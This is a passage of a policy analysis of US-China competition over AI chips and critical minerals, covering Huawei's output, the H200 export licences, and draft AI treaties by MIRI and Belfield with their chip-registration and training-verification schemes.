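Part of the gap comes from what each firm counts. IDC did not say which Nvidia products it included or whether it counted smuggled ones, and Nvidia officially shipped almost nothing new to China in that half-year. If IDC's count of 678,000 Nvidia chips is right, many probably arrived unofficially. In that case, TrendForce's forecast may be fairly accurate for legal sales but greatly understate how much China relies on Nvidia.

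The two kinds of estimate also measure different things. A Chinese company can dominate sales at home because foreign chips are hard to get, while making a tiny share of the world's computing power. Huawei's rotating chairman Eric Xu said the company lacked the capacity to meet even Chinese demand, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*.

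### Memory, factories and lithography

Epoch AI considers a shortage of high-bandwidth memory to be Huawei's main constraint at the moment. *Sanctions are splitting the AI chip market in two* (Heffernan, 2026) reports that CXMT, China's largest maker of ordinary computer memory, has begun small-scale production of HBM3E, an advanced type of high-bandwidth memory. The piece is an investor's commentary that collects figures from other sources.

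China's main foundry, SMIC, makes Huawei's processors with a 7-nanometre process, which is several generations behind TSMC's best. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, an older report from the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, forecast that SMIC would process 60,000 advanced wafers a month in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. If Huawei had all of that capacity, it could get tens of millions of processors a year. But Heffernan cites a CNAS estimate that only 26% of SMIC's 7-nanometre chips work, compared with 90% at TSMC. Processors also need fast memory beside them to be of much use for advanced AI.

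Huawei's chips are also weaker. CNAS estimates that its current Ascend 950 has about half the computing power of Nvidia's four-year-old H100. Huawei has moved up the launch of its next model, the 960DT, from late 2027 to the first quarter of that year, according to The Straits Times' *Huawei speeds up launch of new AI chip to take on Nvidia* (2026). If the 960DT doubles the 950's computing power as planned, it will roughly match the H100. Huawei compensates by linking thousands of chips into one system, which uses much more electricity. Epoch AI expects Huawei's chips to trail Nvidia's by three to four years until 2030.

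Progress is slowest in lithography. China's best-known toolmaker, Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment, announced a machine for 28-nanometre chips in 2023, but according to Heffernan no factory has ever used it. A start-up backed by Huawei has since built China's first prototype of an advanced deep ultraviolet machine. Analysts quoted by United Daily News think the prototype will take several years to match ASML's production models, which are a step below EUV. ASML expects about 20% of its 2026 sales to come from China, so Chinese factories are still expanding with Dutch machines.

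### Licences for chips that mostly stayed at home

In December 2025 Trump allowed Nvidia to sell China the H200, its second-best chip at the time, in return for 25% of the revenue. Under a Commerce Department rule from January 2026, the seller must show that the exports will not reduce supply to American customers and that the buyer screens its own customers, and an independent laboratory in the United States must test the chips, according to Nextgov's *Lawmakers worry over new rule that will allow sales of Nvidia’s H200* (2026). China may buy no more than half as many as Nvidia sells in the United States.

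The House Foreign Affairs Committee published the results on 19 November 2026, the day of the Shenzhen summit. From December 2025 to May 2026 the department approved 879,000 H200s and similar AMD chips for Chinese companies, out of 3.4 million requested (Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China* (2026)). About 31% were for four companies that the Pentagon lists as backed by the Chinese military: Tencent, Alibaba, Baidu and the carmaker BYD.

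In those six months Washington approved about one and a half times as many chips as Huawei shipped in China in the first half of 2026. But hardly any of the approved chips seem to have arrived. In July Jeffrey Kessler, the head of US export controls, told Congress there had been "minimal exports", Shepardson and Freifeld reported for Reuters. Nvidia says it has since stopped shipping H200s to China.

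Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent blames a "paucity of orders" from Chinese buyers, who he says are trying to build up their own chips, according to AsiaOne. Requests for 3.4 million chips suggest that buyers are interested, but Chinese companies need their government's approval to import Nvidia chips, and Heffernan cites a Reuters report that regulators told new data centres with any state funding to use only Chinese chips. The shortage of orders therefore probably reflects Beijing's policy more than the wishes of its AI companies, although the American conditions may have put off some buyers too.

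### Does dependence make the two sides more careful?

David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser at the time of the H200 decision, argued that selling chips to China discourages Huawei and its partners from catching up. If Huawei's chips were everywhere in five years, he said, "that means we lost". On this view, if China depends on Nvidia's chips as the United States depends on Chinese gallium, both have something to lose from a quarrel and will prefer to bargain.

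Stewart Baker, a former National Security Agency official, called the idea that Nvidia's H200 chip could keep China dependent "a delusion". In Free Malaysia Today's *Trump's green light for Nvidia chip sales to China* (2025), he predicts that China will push as hard as possible to build its own industry whatever Washington sells it. James Mulvenon, an expert on the Chinese military, agrees that Beijing does not intend to rely on Western technology in the long run. If they are right, each threat to cut off supplies gives the other side another reason to speed up work on its own supply.

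The H200 licences come close to a test of Sacks's argument, and the result favours his critics. Washington allowed sales of the chips, but Beijing mostly kept them out. Huawei's chip shipments in China rose from just over 300,000 in the first half of 2025 to 572,000 a year later. Western governments have responded similarly to the mineral controls, by paying to build refineries and reopen closed plants. The Australian company Lynas plans to produce yttrium in Malaysia from 2028.

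Both sides want independence, but progress has been slow. The Council on Foreign Relations expects Huawei's output to equal 4% of Nvidia's in 2026 and 2% in 2027, even if Huawei doubles the number of chips it makes, because Nvidia is growing faster. Chinese laboratories still rely on Nvidia chips to train their models. New suppliers of rare earths are years away from replacing China's.

While that lasts, fear of losing supplies seems to limit how far the two governments go. In October 2025 each threatened the other with severe measures, and both retreated within a month. According to a Bloomberg report in The Straits Times, China's mineral controls helped push Washington into that truce. In November 2026 China kept the minerals ban on hold even though it said a new American chip rule breached the presidents' understandings.

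The same fear has not stopped either government from starting a new dispute. The United States issued the chip rule days before a summit, knowing China could cut off its supply of gallium, and China announced its robot controls six weeks before the truce was due to end. The record since 2023 therefore supports the hopeful reading only for the most damaging measures and for short periods. Over several years, both governments have behaved as Baker and Mulvenon would expect.

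The short extensions may even speed up the search for substitutes. A company that buys gallium cannot plan production around a supply that is safe for only two months, so it has good reason to pay for another source even if Beijing never enforces the ban again. A Chinese laboratory choosing between Nvidia and Huawei faces the same problem, because the US government has changed its rules on chip sales to China several times since 2022. Trump and Xi could slow the search for substitutes by agreeing to a multiyear pause at their December meeting in Miami.

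## Draft AI treaties that rely on control of chips

Governments have so far used their power over chip supply mainly to gain an advantage over rivals. Two proposed agreements, neither from a government, would use it to make AI safer. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian research organisation, has drafted a treaty under which the United States and China would lead a worldwide halt to the most advanced AI development. Haydn Belfield, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, proposes that chip-supplying states sell their best chips in large numbers only to countries that regulate advanced AI.

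### A halt led by the United States and China

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) set out MIRI's draft treaty. They define artificial superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity, a much narrower meaning than the Trump administration gives "super intelligence". They believe companies are not on track to make such a system safe, so the halt they propose might have to last decades. Anyone who thinks the danger is small will find the terms far too harsh.

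The draft limits training by the total number of arithmetic operations a developer uses, measured in FLOP.

| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No report or approval |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Report the code and data first; American and Chinese inspectors must approve in writing |
| Over 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned, with possible exceptions such as medical AI |
| Over 10²³ FLOP of further training on a model that predates the agreement | Banned |

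Many existing models are above the limit. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, and between 50 and 100 models had passed 10²⁴ by mid-2025. People could keep using these models but could not train them much further.

The United States and China would have to join first. They would form an Executive Council where either could veto decisions, and a technical body would run the inspections. The Council could later admit states with "specific leverage over AI development", presumably including the main chip suppliers. Taiwan could accept inspections without joining the treaty, as it already does for its nuclear facilities through an arrangement with the United States and the IAEA.

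Members could keep running existing AI services and buying AI chips. Chip-making machines would be harder to buy, because a chip is useful for only a few years but a factory can produce chips for much longer. Without this restriction, a country might join, build up a chip industry and leave. Even a sale between two members would therefore need the consent of the whole Council. For example, China could veto ASML's sale of an EUV machine to Samsung, and the United States could veto a sale to a Chinese foundry.

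Non-members would normally get neither AI chips nor the machines to make them, and could buy other advanced chips only with permission. They could still rent monitored chips in member states. If any country, member or not, tried to build superintelligence, members could impose sanctions and, as a last resort, sabotage or bomb its data centres. The other members would promise not to retaliate.

A member could leave after a year's notice, but would have to hand over or destroy its large chip clusters and chip-making machines during that year. A small state might comply, but nobody could easily make the United States or China dismantle its data centres. For those two, the clause would mainly be a warning of what the other might do. Scher and colleagues mention stronger options, including switches that would let each power permanently disable the other's chips.

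### Chips for countries that regulate AI

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, borrows from the rules on nuclear energy. The IAEA inspects nuclear sites, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) restricts exports of nuclear material to countries that do not accept its safeguards. Belfield proposes an International AI Agency that would set safety standards, check that countries met them and help spread the benefits of AI. Under a Secure Chips Agreement, members would not export large quantities of the best AI chips to any country that failed to meet those standards.

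Belfield wants advanced AI development to continue under supervision. National regulators would require companies to assess the risks of their largest training runs, protect the models from theft and let outsiders test them. He would initially set the threshold at 10²⁶ FLOP, a hundred times the level at which MIRI would ban training, and expects it to rise as models grow.

The first members would be the supplier states (the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea). They already cooperate on export controls, so Belfield's proposed agency could begin with an existing coalition. He expects China to stay out because of its rivalry with the United States, its objections to the chip controls and the allies' fears of espionage.

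Members would gain reliable access to new chips. They would also know that no "compute haven", the AI equivalent of a tax haven, could use chips bought from members to undercut their safety rules. A country that refused to regulate would keep the chips it had but fall behind as better ones appeared.

Belfield gives no procedure for leaving. A buyer that abandoned the standards would presumably lose its right to import chips and could regain it by complying again. A supplier's departure would do more damage. If the Netherlands left, it could license exports of EUV machines to anyone, and the remaining members could respond only with political pressure or controls on the machines' American parts.

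### Checking a limit, from the factory to the training run

Scher and colleagues propose starting verification at the factories, where inspectors would follow production of the processor and its high-bandwidth memory, then packaging, testing and assembly. Inspectors can recognise current AI chips by their large memory and their circuits for multiplying matrices, the main calculation in AI. They could also compare records from different plants. If a packaging plant received enough memory for 10,000 AI chips but reported packaging only 9,000, it would have to explain the difference. These checks require access to the plants, including China's, but no new technology.

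Belfield would then put each chip on a register, with a unique identity and a record of every change of owner. The register would start with reports from just six companies: Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta. Auditors would check a random sample of chips, and the last registered holder would be responsible for any that had disappeared.

MIRI's register would cover any cluster with more than 16 H100-equivalents, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. Three ordinary eight-chip servers in one building would have to be registered. Owners would need approval to move chips, normally with two weeks' notice, and inspectors would have to witness the destruction of broken ones so that owners could not report working chips as scrap and hide them.

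To confirm that a chip is where the register places it, an inspector can visit and leave a camera behind. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, also describe a remote check. A server sends the chip a coded question that only that chip can answer, then times the reply. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If a server in Kuala Lumpur gets an answer over fibre within 2 milliseconds, the chip must be within about 200 kilometres. An answer from Shanghai, roughly 3,750 kilometres away, would take at least 37 milliseconds. (Belfield puts the extra delay for a chip diverted from Europe to China at a few microseconds, but it would be tens of milliseconds and so much easier to detect.)

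A smuggler can delay a chip's reply to the server but cannot make it travel faster, so a distant chip cannot appear to be close. However, someone who extracted the secret key that the chip uses to reply could put it in another device near the server and take the chip anywhere. Scher and Thiergart think chips probably need better protection against tampering before governments can rely on this check. Today's chips also lack the necessary tracking software, and an owner who wanted to avoid detection could decline to install it.

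Inspectors must also look for undeclared data centres. Satellites and electricity records can reveal sites with more than about 10,000 H100-equivalents. Scher and colleagues are unsure whether sites with 1,000 could be found, and expect those with fewer than 100 to be quite difficult to find. Their draft lets the Council demand entry to a suspected site within 24 hours, up to 20 times a year in each country.

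The Council decides by consensus, and the draft lets a suspected member keep its vote. The United States and China could therefore each veto a surprise inspection on its own territory, so the power to demand entry to an undeclared site would be weakest in the two countries with the most compute. Each would still have inspectors at the other's declared sites, and could still use spies and satellites.

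### Detecting forbidden training

Even at a declared site, inspectors need to know whether the chips are running an old model or training a new one. One way to prevent large training runs is to slow the connections between chips, because training a model requires chips to exchange far more data than running one does. Scher and Thiergart give the example of 128 chips with fast links to each other but a slow link to everything else. The slow link could carry a chatbot's answers but not the data that chips exchange during a large training run. Engineers could probably set this up with small changes to existing equipment. However, researchers are finding ways to train models over slower links, which is one reason MIRI's draft also restricts research into such methods.

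Inspectors could instead account for how each chip's working time is used. A data centre with 1,000 H100s, for example, provides 720,000 chip-hours in 30 days. On MIRI's assumptions about speed, a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP takes about 281,000 chip-hours. If inspectors can confirm how the chips were used for 600,000 chip-hours, the remaining 120,000 are not enough for a banned run.

The remaining hours are a bigger problem if the operator can save its progress and continue the next month. Three months would leave 360,000 unexplained chip-hours, enough for a banned run. A run of 10²² FLOP, which the operator would have to report, takes only about 2,800 chip-hours. Inspectors would have to account for more than 99.6% of a month's chip-hours to rule out a secret run of that size.

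They also need a way to check the operator's records. They could repeat a sample of the declared work and compare the results, but the computer they used would then hold the operator's code and data. Both governments would need to trust that computer. Scher and Thiergart consider this difficult to arrange. They also describe a secure processor that would sit beside each AI chip, record some of the chip's activity and destroy itself if anyone tampered with it.

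| Step | What inspectors can use now | What needs more development |
|---|---|---|
| Count new chips | Visits to factories and packaging plants | Nothing essential |
| Register chips | Serial numbers, sales records, audits | Nothing essential |
| Check location | Visits and cameras | Timed replies from tamper-resistant chips |
| Inspect data centres | Visits, satellites, electricity records | Remote checks that protect secrets |
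| Detect training | Slow links; switching chips off | Trusted computers for repeating work; secure processors |

In late 2025, Scher and colleagues knew of no significant recent progress on the built-in controls. They thought controls that could withstand a capable government were two to five years away. Adding them to existing chips might then take only one or two years if inspectors already knew where the chips were. Until then, inspectors would have to stay on site or keep the chips switched off. The American chip rule of November 2026 also does without built-in controls and relies on paperwork.

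### A country that imports all its chips

A hypothetical country with no chip industry has 12,640 H100-equivalents: 12,000 in a commercial data centre, 600 at a university and 40 at a start-up. The table shows how both treaty designs would apply to this country.

| Situation | MIRI's draft | Secure Chips Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| It joins | Inspectors monitor the data centre; the university and start-up probably move their chips to a larger site and use them remotely | It passes a law on advanced AI and the agency checks its safeguards |
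| It wants more chips | Normally approved | Allowed while it complies |
| It wants to train a national model | Needs American and Chinese approval above 10²² FLOP; banned above 10²⁴ | Extra scrutiny only above about 10²⁶ FLOP |
| It stays out | No new AI chips; pressure to give up or open its existing clusters | No large deliveries of the best chips |
| It joins and later leaves | Must surrender or destroy all three clusters | Probably keeps its chips but cannot replace them with the best new ones |

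The commercial data centre could reach MIRI's threshold for banned training runs in about 23 hours, but would need more than three months to reach Belfield's threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP. Belfield's threshold would therefore hardly affect this country. Under MIRI's draft, the country's engineers could run existing models but would need foreign permission to train even a modest one.

Staying out of MIRI's agreement would be dangerous for the country as well as inconvenient. The draft allows only members under supervision to have chips that would be risky without it, so the country could not expect others to ignore the 12,000 it already had. Scher and colleagues describe continued use of chips as a "positive incentive" to join, but to a country that bought its chips legally, this would feel more like a threat.

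Belfield's agreement could also become harsher on countries that leave it. One control he suggests is a processor that slows or stops a chip unless another party keeps renewing its permission. If a departing country's newer chips had this control, suppliers could switch them off.

### Chips already sold or smuggled

A register of new chips does not show where older chips are or how many chips have been smuggled into China. 6,600 H100-equivalents, one per cent of Epoch AI's middle estimate of the number smuggled, could complete a training run at MIRI's limit in less than two days.

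Scher and colleagues propose investigating sales records, electricity use and the black market to find hidden chips, and offering asylum to whistleblowers. They also set the limit low on purpose. The same 6,600 hidden chips would need about six months to reach 10²⁶ FLOP, so inspectors would have some time to find them before they finished a training run of that size.

The draft treaty gives countries 120 days to locate and register every cluster above 16 H100-equivalents. They would probably miss that deadline, since the timetable in the draft's appendix allows until the second year for the smallest clusters. Scher and colleagues expect most chips to be secured quickly because large sites hold most of them, but a government could still hide chips by deliberately spreading them across small sites.

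Belfield argues that hidden chips soon become obsolete because companies need each new generation to stay competitive. He also considered smuggling insignificant in 2024, a view that is hard to maintain given Epoch AI's estimate. His argument about obsolescence is stronger, but it would not apply under MIRI's draft, which also restricts research into better chips. If chips stopped improving, hidden ones would lose value only as they wore out.

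### A separate Chinese supply chain

Belfield's agreement could slow China down but could not control the chips China makes. China might supply those chips to countries that fail the agency's tests. This danger is limited for now because Huawei cannot meet demand at home. Belfield thinks an independent supply chain is "years if not decades away", so his agreement might have time to become established, though it would also encourage China to build that supply chain faster.

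MIRI's draft deals with the problem by including China. Inspectors would watch Chinese factories as well as TSMC's, and any plant they could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips. China would have to reveal how much it can produce, and it might expect this to lead to tighter export controls. Coe and Vaynman found this kind of security risk behind many failed arms agreements.

The ban on research into better AI chips would also freeze China's hardware several years behind Nvidia's. In return, the United States would give up much of its hardware advantage in training, because a thousand H100s can reach the 10²⁴ FLOP limit in 12 days and both countries have far more chips than that. The United States could still run many more copies of existing models, so the bargain would not make the two countries equal.

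### Better algorithms

A limit on compute weakens as developers learn to train equally capable models with less of it. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of ability falls to a third each year. At that rate, three years of progress would cut it by a factor of 27. A group with 16 unregistered H100s would now need two years to complete a training run at the banned level of compute. Three years from now, it could train an equally capable model in 27 days.

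Scher and colleagues propose restricting research that would make general AI more capable or cheaper to train. Governments would interview researchers, track where they work and place auditors in some organisations. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading companies have only about 5,000 technical staff, but about 70,000 people attend the main conferences. A small team with a new idea might also need little hardware. Such research would probably be even harder to restrict than the RSA encryption algorithm was.

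Without the restrictions on research, the draft's limits on chips would work only temporarily. Inspectors could lower the thresholds each year, but they would eventually have to monitor ordinary computers, which Scher and colleagues reject as morally undesirable. Their proposal shows more clearly than most that a lasting halt conflicts with scientific freedom.

Belfield acknowledges that large improvements in algorithms or in training across distant sites would make his designs much less useful. He wants tests of finished models as well as limits based on compute. The tests could catch some small but dangerous models, but a regulator has to know that a model exists before testing it, and a rising compute threshold would let more models go unreported.

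Neither design deals well with models that become dangerous without further training. MIRI's draft focuses on training because, in August 2025, its writers doubted that existing models could do much to advance superintelligence by themselves. Models have improved since then, so a treaty signed now might have to control what models do as well as how they are trained. Inspectors would then need to see far more of users' work.

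### Who sets the terms?

The NPT allows five countries to have nuclear weapons and bars its other members from having them. Belfield expects critics to see a similar unfairness in an agreement that lets chip suppliers decide who may buy. He names the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia as buyers that might object. He replies that export controls already restrict the world market, whereas his agreement would give countries a way to qualify for chips.

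Recent events make this reply more persuasive for countries such as Malaysia, which had no say in the American chip rule of November 2026. A published standard would be an improvement if buyers could appeal and suppliers had to meet it too. If the suppliers alone judged compliance, they could still favour their friends.

The reply is weaker for China. Belfield wrote that the controls cut off all Chinese access to advanced chips, so his agreement would at least offer a way back. Washington has since approved some sales, but Beijing then discouraged them, so China might not change its AI laws to get chips it no longer wants to depend on.

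MIRI's draft creates a different inequality, between the two great powers and everyone else. The Netherlands would lose control of ASML's sales even though no other member could replace ASML's machines. Dutch officials already object to American pressure over their export licences, so they would have reason to demand a seat on the Council. Another seat would add another veto and slow decisions. A country that only buys chips would have little chance of getting a seat because it has nothing to withhold.

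### Would the leading states sign?

Scher and colleagues accept that neither the US nor the Chinese government was worried enough in 2025 to agree to a halt. They expect this to change if leaders come to believe there is even a 10% chance of human extinction, and they want a draft treaty ready when that happens. This is a reasonable argument for drafting early, but it does not show that leaders in both countries will reach that conclusion at the same time. If only one government were convinced, the other could demand major concessions in return for signing.

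Belfield's proposal requires less agreement because China does not have to join, but it depends on an American government that wants to regulate advanced AI. In 2024 it could build on President Biden's executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. Pax Silica has given the supplier states a larger coalition, but no safety standards that could become conditions for buying chips.

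Both proposals therefore require a legal power that governments use for a different purpose. The United States can already demand information about chips in foreign data centres, but it has not offered to let an international agency inspect the chips in its own.

### From disclosure to inspection

Scher and colleagues outline a path on which confidence-building measures come first. They present it as one possibility rather than a recommendation:

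1. The American and Chinese leaders make a joint declaration on responsible AI. They promise not to be the first to use AI in cyber attacks on power grids, hospitals and other critical services.
2. Officials open secure lines, exchange confidential yearly reports on their most important AI systems, and announce large training runs in advance. The reports include where data centres are and how much capacity they have.
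3. The two countries test inspection methods on each other while they negotiate limits.
4. They bring the full agreement into force and extend it to other states.

In MIRI's path, the Lima statement on nuclear weapons is a starting point for step 1, and the incident channel that Washington and Beijing agreed on in September 2026 resembles the secure lines in step 2. The published September texts do not provide for yearly reports on data centres or notice of training runs, so most of the preparation for chip limits has yet to begin.

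Each government could check the other's yearly reports against satellite images and its own intelligence. If a report left out a large data centre, the other side could ask about it before any limit depended on the answer. Several accurate reports would also give inspectors a better starting point for a register. But a government that planned to cheat later might leave out a site from the beginning, so accurate reports about known sites could not prove that there were no others.

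Belfield relies more on the AI institutes. Their joint tests could lead to common standards, then remote monitoring, and eventually trial inspections. The institutes have made progress on testing, but checking a model that a company provides is much easier than finding one that it has hidden. Belfield also notes that the IAEA agreed its model terms for inspections only in the early 1970s, more than a decade after it was founded.

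An early AI agreement could cover only what governments can detect. The 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty allowed underground nuclear tests because other countries could not reliably detect them. An AI agreement could start with the largest data centres and leave out small clusters until inspection improved. Before that, the United States and China could each open one commercial data centre with older chips, where engineers from both countries could test slow links and chip-hour accounts. Such a trial would reveal few military secrets, and either government could stop it without breaking a treaty.
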